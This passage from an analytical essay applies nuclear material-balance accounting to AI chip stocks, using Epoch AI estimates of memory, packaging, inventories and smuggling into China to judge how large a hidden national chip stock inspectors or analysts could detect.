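The known designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The components are advanced logic wafers, which manufacturers cut into processor dies; high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor; and a packaging process called CoWoS, which TSMC uses to join the two.

Unlike MUF, this residual should be positive even if nothing is missing, because other companies use the same components and some packaging capacity goes unused. A negative residual would mean that the chip counts, the amounts per chip or the supply figures were wrong.

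For memory, which the model measures in dollars, the amount used is

units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that pass testing. The formula includes it because TSMC discards the memory in a failed package along with everything else. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, making those chips required $2.46 billion of memory if the yield was 95%, or $2.60 billion if it was 90%.

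The logic wafer count needs a second correction, for dies that fail before packaging. Typically 50 to 85% of dies pass. If an analyst assumes 70% and the true figure is 60%, the estimated number of wafers is 14% too low. Such errors are systematic because the analyst applies the same yield to every chip of a type.

The supply estimates also contain errors. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between outside estimates for the end of each year. To estimate the size of the memory market, it divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share. If a supplier sold $4 billion of memory in a quarter, estimating its share at 50% when it was really 55% would put the market at $8 billion instead of $7.3 billion. Epoch AI keeps the quarterly estimates consistent with yearly market totals from the memory maker Micron, about $18 billion for 2024 and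 $35 billion for 2025, so if one quarter is too high, the others tend to be too low.

### Timing

A chip sold in May could contain memory that went into packaging in March. Epoch AI assumes packaging starts eight weeks before sale, and assigns two thirds of the memory and packaging for each quarter's chip sales to the quarter before. For logic wafers, it assumes ten weeks and assigns 77% to the quarter before.

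The true lags vary, but an error in the assumed lag partly cancels out, because a longer lag takes some chips out of the quarter and brings others in. Only the growth in sales between quarters remains as an error, so the lag would make no difference if sales were constant. Suppose the chips sold in two successive quarters contain memory worth $5 billion and $6 billion. By the two-thirds rule, memory use in the first quarter is a third of $5 billion plus two thirds of $6 billion, or $5.67 billion. If the true lag is a full quarter, memory use is $6 billion. With a supply of $7 billion, the residual is then $1 billion instead of $1.33 billion.

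Two versions of the model show how the assumed lag affects a yearly figure. An earlier version by Epoch AI used a lag of 16 weeks for logic wafers and put the four designers' share of 2025 supply at about 12%. The later version uses ten weeks and gives about 10%. The number of wafers assigned to AI chips hardly changed, from roughly 400,000 to 380,000. The earlier share was higher mainly because the longer lag compared those wafers with supply from an earlier period, when TSMC was producing less.

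The error from assigning a batch of chips to the wrong quarter is not offset in this way. Chip production appears to have used too little material in one quarter, as if someone else had taken the rest, and too much in the adjacent quarter. The largest such batches are chips that Nvidia made but did not sell.

### Unsold chips

In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI divides the write-down by the cost of making an H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as outside reports. Dividing by the selling price, about $11,400, would have given only 170,000.

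Estimates based on sales revenue leave these chips out, although they used as much memory as any others. If memory made up 55% of their cost, as it did for all the tracked chips in 2024, they contained about $1 billion of memory. By Epoch AI's dating, a little under half of that memory went into packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and the rest in the first quarter of 2025. The next table shows how the memory residual would change under other treatments.

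| Treatment of the unsold H20s | Residual, Q4 2024 | Residual, Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As Epoch AI dates them | $2.65 billion (36%) | $0.94 billion (15%) |
| All in the first quarter of 2025 | $3.1 billion (42%) | $0.45 billion (7%) |
| Left out | $3.1 billion (42%) | $1.5 billion (23%) |

Moving the whole batch into 2025 adds half a billion dollars to the memory unaccounted for at the end of 2024, but the total for the two quarters stays at $3.6 billion. Leaving the chips out adds about $1 billion to that total.

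The second batch has more computing capacity. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for sale to China once exports were allowed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about that many H100s and H200s combined between January and October of that year. An analyst who used sales to estimate production would miss nearly half of the Hopper chips made in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 45% of the stock in the third quarter, because Nvidia is unlikely to hold finished chips for long but had largely switched to Blackwell by the end of the year. Epoch AI calls this timing significantly uncertain.

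Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 shows $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of work in process. To avoid counting the H200s twice, Epoch AI subtracts their cost, $2.45 billion, from the finished goods before converting the rest into Blackwell chips. For work in process, it has to guess what share of the chips already contain memory. It now assumes 70%, up from half in the earlier version.

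The balance sheet date causes a further error, because Nvidia's financial year ends almost four weeks after the calendar year. Epoch AI assigns all the work in process to the fourth quarter, though some of it must belong to January. The memory residual for that quarter is only 3%, or about $340 million. If the unfinished chips contained $3.5 billion of memory and a tenth of that memory went into packaging in January, the true residual would be twice as large.

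The other designers' stocks are even less certain. AMD does not report how much of its stock consists of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates the share at 15 to 70%. Epoch AI has no stock figures for Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. It instead extrapolates their deliveries into early 2026, and thinks its estimate of their component use is probably too low.

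### The residuals

| Component | Period | Used by the four designers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2024 | 66% | 34% |
| Memory | 2025 | 90% | 10% |
| Packaging | Q4 2024 | 98% | 2% |
| Packaging | Q1 2025 | 99% | 1% |
| Packaging | 2025 | 87% | 13% |
| Logic wafers | 2025 | 10% | 90% |

The logic residual is almost useless for checking chip counts, because phones and other devices use most advanced wafers. If Epoch AI's estimate of 3-nanometre supply is 8.5% too high, as the comparison with SemiAnalysis suggests, the excess is about 110,000 wafers a year, more than a quarter of all the wafers the four designers' AI chips needed.

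Epoch AI puts the probability that the four designers' memory use exceeded total supply in 2025 at about 5%. If the error is roughly normal, the residual of 10% is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is the usual alarm threshold for MUF. The standard deviation is then about 6% of supply, and a 90% interval runs from zero to 20%. A memory price 10% higher than Epoch AI assumed would by itself reduce the residual to 1%. The research firm TrendForce gives the same four designers a combined share of 95%, which leaves a residual of 5%.

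The 2024 residual is much more reliable. The same 10% increase in price would lower the figure for the last quarter only from 36% to 30%. Epoch AI's FAQ puts this residual at about 38%. Even if the error for a single quarter is twice the error for a year, 36% is three standard deviations from zero, so other buyers almost certainly took a large part of the memory.

Epoch AI links the residual to Chinese companies' stockpiling of memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of memory to China in that month alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) values them at about $1.4 billion, assuming 16-gigabyte stacks, which would explain about half of the $2.65 billion residual. If the stacks were 24 gigabytes, they would be worth over $2 billion and leave little of the residual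 unexplained.

The stockpiling probably happened, but the residual is weaker evidence for it than Epoch AI suggests. The four designers' share of memory was between 64 and 68% throughout 2024, so the residual was already at least 32% in the earlier quarters. Its dollar value grew sharply at the end of the year mainly because the whole market grew. The residual's fall of 21 percentage points to 15% in the next quarter is more striking, but it is only 1.2 standard deviations of the change if each quarter has an independent standard deviation of 12% of supply. Assigning $0.7 billion of memory to the wrong one of the two quarters would be enough to produce it.

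The stockpile also doesn't help to choose between the estimates for Huawei. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million stacks are enough for 1.75 million 910Bs. If a 910C needs twice as many, they are enough for 875,000 910Cs. Both numbers are above the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025.

Packaging gives the best check against overestimates, at least for the two quarters when the designers used almost all of the supply. Nvidia uses more than half of it, so if its chip counts for those quarters were 10% higher, total use would be about 104% of supply. That would not prove the counts wrong, because estimates of capacity at the end of 2024 range from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI warns that many simulation runs already put use above supply in the first quarter of 2025.

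Component supply for 2025 as a whole leaves more room, and the balance could not have settled either of the disputed counts. A film in Huang's keynote describes 32 Blackwell dies on one packaging wafer, which makes 16 chips. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's estimate would therefore need about 29,000 wafers, or a third of the year's packaging residual, and would use roughly half of the memory residual. Both Huang's 3 million and the lower estimate are thus compatible with the supply of components.

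The first Trainium2 estimate would also have passed this check. It was 2 million chips delivered in 2025, while the later estimate is about 1.1 million. With the later figure, Amazon's chips took about 7% of that year's packaging capacity, and the four designers together used 87%. The total would have been about 93% with the first estimate, still below the limit.

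## A national chip balance with all its terms

Take an invented country that had 4.0 million AI chips at the start of a year, made 3.0 million more, exported 0.5 million and scrapped 0.3 million. Its government declares a closing stock of 6.2 million. The balance is

4.0 + 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 6.2 = 0

so no chips appear to be missing. To work out how many chips the government could still be hiding, an outside analyst needs the error of every term.

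In the first case below, the analyst estimates opening stock and production from company revenue, and both estimates carry the 7.5% error in the H100's 2024 price. The analyst takes exports from trade records and estimates retirements from an assumed service life. In the second case, auditors have access to the records of chipmakers, exporters and data centres.

| Term | Chips, millions | Error from outside estimates | SD, thousands | Error with audited records | SD, thousands |
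|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | +4.0 | 7.5% | 300 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Production | +3.0 | 7.5% | 225 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Exports | −0.5 | 20% | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| Retirements | −0.3 | 50% | 150 | 10% | 30 |
| Declared closing stock | −6.2 | 1% | 62 | 1% | 62 |

The errors in opening stock and production are correlated, because the analyst estimates both by dividing revenue by the same uncertain price. The next table shows the total variance with and without the covariance. The figures for the audited case are based on the assumption that the auditors make the same error in both terms.

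| Variance, (thousand chips)² | Estimates, shared price error | Estimates, independent errors | Audited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 90,000 | 90,000 | 400 |
| Production | 50,600 | 50,600 | 200 |
| Covariance of the two | 135,000 | – | 600 |
| Exports | 10,000 | 10,000 | 25 |
| Retirements | 22,500 | 22,500 | 900 |
| Closing stock | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Total | 312,000 | 177,000 | 6,000 |
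| **Sigma, million chips** | **0.56** | **0.42** | **0.08** |
| **Detectable gap (3.29 sigma), million chips** | **1.8** | **1.4** | **0.25** |

With outside estimates, the country would have to hide 1.8 million chips, more than half a year's production, before the analyst had a 95% chance of detecting it. An analyst who overlooked the covariance would set the alarm threshold at 0.69 million chips instead of 0.92 million, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 11%.

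### Why the shared error adds up

Suppose the amounts in the first table are the true ones, and the analyst uses a chip price so low that every count based on it is 7.5% too high. The analyst then puts opening stock at 4.3 million and production at 3.225 million. The government counts its chips without using a price, so its closing stock stays at 6.2 million. The balance therefore shows an apparent loss of 525,000 chips that never existed.

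Opening stock and production are both added in the balance, so the shared error acts on their sum, 7.0 million chips. In a plant's balance, by contrast, the opening and closing inventories have opposite signs, so a shared error mostly cancels.

The balance can reveal hidden chips only if the analyst estimates the closing stock from a source other than revenue, and then the price error does not cancel. If the closing stock also came from revenue, the price error would mostly cancel here too. It would act on only 4.0 + 3.0 − 6.2 = 0.8 million chips and contribute 60,000. But that closing stock would just be the sum of past sales minus exports and retirements, so the balance would come to about zero however many chips the country had hidden.

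An error of 7.5% is also optimistic. Epoch AI's published unit counts for Nvidia's main chips imply an error of about 10%, which would raise sigma to 0.73 million and the detectable gap to 2.4 million. Both percentages leave out uncertainty about where the chips went after sale, which matters for a national stock.

### Old chips and new ones

Auditors can get records for new chips more easily than for old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no one who has tracked them centrally.

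If the country audited everything except its opening stock, the opening stock would keep its error of 300,000 chips. Sigma would be 310,000 chips and the detectable gap 1.0 million, four times what it would be with fully audited records. The opening-stock error would shrink only as the old chips left service or if inspectors counted them, so better records in later years would not reduce it.

The government could also declare its opening stock. If both declarations had the same 1% error, that error would apply only to the 2.2 million difference between the two stocks. Even with outside estimates for production, exports and retirements, the detectable gap would fall to 0.95 million. But any chips hidden before the first declaration would be missing from both stocks, so they would not appear in the balance.

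### Exports

Two countries' customs records of the same trade can differ by much more than 20%. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares both countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. These are paired data, but the difference is probably due to smuggling. China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. Part of the difference could have an innocent cause, for example if servers travelled through Hong Kong and the exporter recorded that as their destination.

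At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the largest American smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or a fifth of the hypothetical country's exports.

Trade records also cover more than AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Much of that growth was probably AI servers, but an analyst has to guess how much. If the true share is 80% and the analyst assumes 90%, the chip estimate is about 13% too high, and the same error recurs every month.

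False paperwork makes recorded exports too low and almost never too high, so it does not behave like a random error. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipper who declared the servers as electric components. Tracing individual shipments finds only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value was $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the mismatch that Juniewicz found on the Malaysian route alone.

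If smugglers take 100,000 chips out of the invented country, the balance shows an apparent loss of 100,000. It would show the same loss if the government had hidden those chips in a bunker. An analyst who finds a gap therefore still has to find out whether the chips are in the country.

Chips in transit cause a similar problem. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. If the exporting country counted them as exports to China and China counted only chips that had reached the mainland, they would be in neither country's closing stock. The 600,000 chips equal slightly more than one sigma of the invented country's balance. The two sides would have to agree in advance on when a chip leaves one country's account and enters the other's.

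### Retirements

Epoch AI does not model retirements in its sales data. It says that chips generally last several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that retirements probably have little effect on the cumulative stock because most chips are recent. Omitting retirements is reasonable for a world total, but in a national balance they are the third-largest source of error despite being the smallest term.

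The 50% error corresponds to roughly a year's uncertainty about how long chips last. An opening stock of 4.0 million and production of 3.0 million imply that production has been growing about 1.75-fold a year. If every chip lasts exactly four years, this year's retirements equal production four years ago, which is 3.0/1.75⁴, or 0.32 million.

| Service life, years | Retirements this year, millions |
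|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.10 |

A wrong service life also affects the opening stock, because the analyst has to subtract the chips that left service in earlier years, about 0.4 million at the same growth rate. If chips wear out sooner than the analyst assumes, the estimate of the opening stock is too high and the estimate of this year's retirements is too low, and both errors increase the apparent loss. The 50% error then applies to 0.7 million chips instead of 0.3 million, and sigma rises from 0.56 to 0.64 million.

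The meaning of "retired" is also unclear. A company may remove a chip from a data centre because newer ones are cheaper to run, but the old chip still works and can be sold or stored. If the account is meant to reveal hidden computing capacity, a chip should be subtracted only after it has been destroyed or exported. Otherwise a government could report 300,000 chips as retired, scrap 200,000 and keep the other 100,000.

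### Chips smuggled to China

American officials would be most interested in China's balance, and smuggled chips are one of its larger terms. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

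Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first, from the supply side, adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that capacity, one involving employees of the server maker Super Micro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light.

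That share is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% interval is 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. The resulting estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to roughly 130,000 from the known cases after the discount. The same cases would imply 1.3 million if the share were 10%, and only about 165,000 if it were 80%.

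The other estimate starts from the vendors in China. It multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's model treats shared errors more carefully than most. If 75 vendors' sales varied independently, the vendors who sold more than average would largely offset those who sold less, and the total would have an error of only about 16%, even though one vendor may sell sixty times as much as another. Epoch AI therefore adds an error common to all the vendors. It also adds an error common to all of 2025, which the model divides into three periods (before, during and after a US ban on the H20 chip). With only independent errors for each period, the 2025 total would look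 more precise than the 2024 total, which comes from a single draw.

The final step is more questionable. Epoch AI averages the simulated draws of the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply side. Using the logarithmic conversion applied to chip prices, the spread falls from 66 to 70% for each estimate to 52% for the combination. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors, but both rely heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, and five small cases appear in both lists.

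Other published estimates are similar but are not independent either. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings averaged about 1,200 chips each, and card listings about 400. If no two sellers were advertising the same chips, this implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

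Estimates of smuggling also use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count is similar, at 466,000 chips. Its figure of 660,000 is in H100 equivalents, and is higher because many of the chips are newer models that each count as more than one H100.

### The smuggling estimate and the error of the stock

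The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, with a standard deviation of about 8.5%, or 1.7 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling is 0.4 standard deviations, and its upper limit is slightly below one. An analyst who subtracted all known holdings from total sales would have little chance of detecting the smuggled chips, even with a perfect record of those holdings.

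A simple bookkeeping mistake can involve more chips than smuggling does. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other" in its ownership data. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the estimated total. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the same data.

For China alone, the smuggling estimate would account for most of the uncertainty in the balance. Its interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 400,000, or 20% of the country's total stock of roughly 2 million. Even if every other term were exact, the detectable gap would be 1.3 million, about two thirds of China's estimated stock. Direct evidence about the stock does not help much. The Federal Reserve (2026) includes only verified Chinese systems in its comparison of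 computing capacity and treats the result as a lower bound. An analyst cannot use that figure as a closing stock with a normally distributed error, because all of the error is in one direction.

A balance for a single company can be much more precise. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips. If each count had an error of 1%, sigma would be about 1,600 chips, so miscounting could not plausibly explain the gap. The missing chips could instead be in a warehouse, at a site Nvidia had not visited, or with a legitimate buyer. Epoch AI allows for this by including zero in its range for the number of chips that Megaspeed diverted to China.

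### How large a hidden stock would matter

The IAEA compares sigma-MUF with the significant quantity. Chips have no agreed equivalent, and Scher and Thiergart think it is too early to choose one. They ask whether inspectors should monitor every data centre with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their example of a large training run uses 100,000 H100s. A state could split these among 20 sites of 5,000 each, with some loss of efficiency, so they conclude that even clusters of 5,000 chips may matter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for several months. They want states to be able to rule out both hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

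The next table shows how likely the balance is to detect hidden stocks of various sizes at a 5% false alarm rate. It treats every chip as an H100.

| Hidden chips | Detected with outside estimates | Detected with audited records |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 36% |
| 250,000 | 12% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | almost 100% |

With outside estimates, the detectable gap of 1.8 million chips would be enough for 18 simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. With audited records, the detectable gap would be enough for between two and three such runs. To detect 5,000 hidden chips 95% of the time, the balance would need a sigma of about 1,500 chips, or 0.025% of the closing stock. Similarly, a large reprocessing plant would need a sigma of 0.03% of throughput to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

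The number of chips that matters may also shrink. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 11,000 within two years, while the same percentage error would correspond to more chips as the stock grew. They also say the limit might not have to fall so fast, because whoever has the most chips benefits from the better methods too. If an agreement concerns only the most capable models of the day, small hidden stocks therefore matter less.

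They also want verification to make a violation far harder for a state, for instance by making it take over 100 times as long. If a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, a state with only 1,000 hidden chips would need 25 years. By that standard, the tolerable hidden stock is 1,000 chips, and a balance of millions of chips with errors measured in percent could not verify a limit that small.

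Looking for the buildings instead also has limits. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so they favour tracking the chips themselves. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, three of the six kinds of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, could reveal a hidden site without counting chips, but their effectiveness is uncertain. If they worked independently of the audited balance, they would together need a 92% chance of finding 100,000 hidden chips to raise the overall chance of detection to 95%.

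### What records and inspections could supply

The proposals for near-term verification would improve some terms of the balance much more than others. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states report where their AI chips are and keep a registry of owners and locations. Inspectors would check the registry by looking for a random sample of the chips. Factory records would supply the production term for new chips.

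Export records could supply the exports term, but they are less useful for stocks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of cumulative shipments but not of what a site currently contains. Only foreign data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Records also become harder to follow as chips move away from the manufacturer. Nvidia sells through a few large distributors, which sell on to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because smugglers can forge papers, and that of on-site inspections as high.

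An inspection of a random sample can be surprisingly powerful against one kind of deception. Suppose the government declares 6.2 million chips, but 100,000 of them have left the country. If inspectors choose n serial numbers at random, the chance that they pick no missing chip is

(1 − 100,000/6,200,000)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is 185. Even if only 5,000 chips are missing, about 3,700 checks are enough. The inspectors do not have to estimate the total, so the percentage errors of the balance don't enter the calculation.

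This works only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake one. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro of shipping servers to China and leaving non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for the inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly pretended to work for the site's law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives and test whether the equipment works. They also suggest asking the owner to send back selected chips at short notice, which would be hard for an owner who had only replicas. Finally, they propose locating a chip by measuring how quickly it answers trusted servers, but this gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, such as those in Hong Kong.

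Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, because their serial numbers are not on the government's list. To find those, inspectors need the factories' list. If it contains 7.0 million serial numbers and the government can account for only 6.9 million through export papers, proof of destruction or a place in a data centre, the difference is 100,000 identified chips, with no sigma. Besides reducing the errors in the balance, a complete registry would therefore make the country less like a bulk plant and more like a store of fuel assemblies, where any missing item needs an explanation. Chips made before the registry began would still have to go through the statistical balance.

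### Does a declaration have a measurement error?

The balance assigns an error of 1% to the declared closing stock. One can object to this because chips are discrete items with serial numbers, so a correct count is exact and any other figure is a mistake or a lie. A government that lies chooses the number, so its false declarations need not average out to the true count. An allowance of 1% would also be generous. A government that knew the allowance could hide 62,000 chips, enough for twelve clusters of 5,000, and remain within one standard deviation.

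The opposite view starts from how officials would compile the figure. Hundreds of operators report the 6.2 million chips to a ministry, and they may count on different days, leave out chips that are broken or still in boxes, or include a chip that another company is renting and has also reported. The country makes about 8,200 chips a day, so if the government's figure were a week out of date on average, it would be about 58,000 chips too low, or 0.9% of the stock, even if nobody had lied or miscounted. Delays in installation can matter even more. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered, even if they are not yet running. If the government declared only chips already running and installation took three months, the two figures would differ by 750,000.

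The second view is right about honest declarations, because other officials repeating an honest count would get a slightly different number, and that error should be included in sigma. The first view is right about dishonest declarations, since a false count is part of the hypothesis being tested, as it is in nuclear accounts.

A government can usually resolve a disputed chip count by going back to the serial numbers, whereas a laboratory cannot remove the systematic error in a plutonium analysis by repeating it. It would therefore be reasonable to accept the 1% allowance for error in a first declaration, then require the government to explain any discrepancy, chip by chip, before the next one. The allowance should be based on recounts by inspectors, since a government that chose its own would have a reason to choose a large one.

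### What target values for chips would have to specify

All the errors in the balance are assumptions or come from a few published ranges. A set of target values like the IAEA's would give analysts common figures to start from. The next table shows what such a set might contain. The numbers come from this section's balance, except for the 3% for a single site, which is invented.

| Term and method | One determination | Random part | Shared part | Data needed |
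|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, from revenue and price | One chip type, one quarter | not defined | 7.5–10% | Companies' published unit totals |
| Production, from factory records | One factory, one month | not defined | 0.5% | Audits of serial numbers |
| Exports, from customs records | One route, one year | not defined | 20% | Both countries' records of the same trade |
| Retirements, from service life | One year's purchases | not defined | 50% | Operators' disposal records |
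| Closing stock, from declarations | One site | 3% | 1% | Recounts by inspectors |

Separating random errors from shared ones matters as much in a chip balance as it does at a nuclear plant. If 500 sites of equal size each miscount their chips by 3%, independently of one another, the error in the national total is only 0.13%. But if every site leaves out boxed chips because the form does not mention them, the percentage error does not shrink as more sites report.

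Anyone giving a value for the shared part would also have to say how long the error lasts and which other terms it affects. For the revenue method, the table of target values would need a note that the price error usually persists from year to year and applies to opening stock as well as production. Without that note, an analyst could easily calculate sigma as 0.42 million instead of 0.56 million. The entries marked "not defined" need the same caution as the asterisks in the IAEA's tables.

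If the balance is kept in H100-equivalents rather than chips, each chip type has to have the same rating in every term. If the table rates a chip at 2.5 H100-equivalents when 2.3 would be better, the opening stock, production and closing stock are all too high, and the error mostly cancels, like a laboratory bias that affects both receipts and shipments. If the analyst used one rating and the government another, the difference would appear as a gap in the balance.

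Better data would take years to collect. The IAEA has more than three decades of paired measurements, while the chip estimates can be compared with only three company totals. The closing stock would be the easiest place to start. If inspectors recounted 30 sites, they could estimate the random error of a site's count to within about 13%. Estimating the systematic error that sites share would take longer, because all the sites in one country may be following the same faulty instructions, so each country provides only one observation of that error per year.

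For exports, the available pairs of customs records already include false entries. If analysts set the target value for customs records from trade between Malaysia and China, where one side recorded six times as much as the other, they would count smuggling as normal error, and a later gap of the same kind would no longer raise an alarm. They would first have to decide which routes they trust. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, introduced in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate how AI chips are distributed among countries. Comparing both sides' records on the database's less suspicious routes might give a first estimate of the ordinary error.
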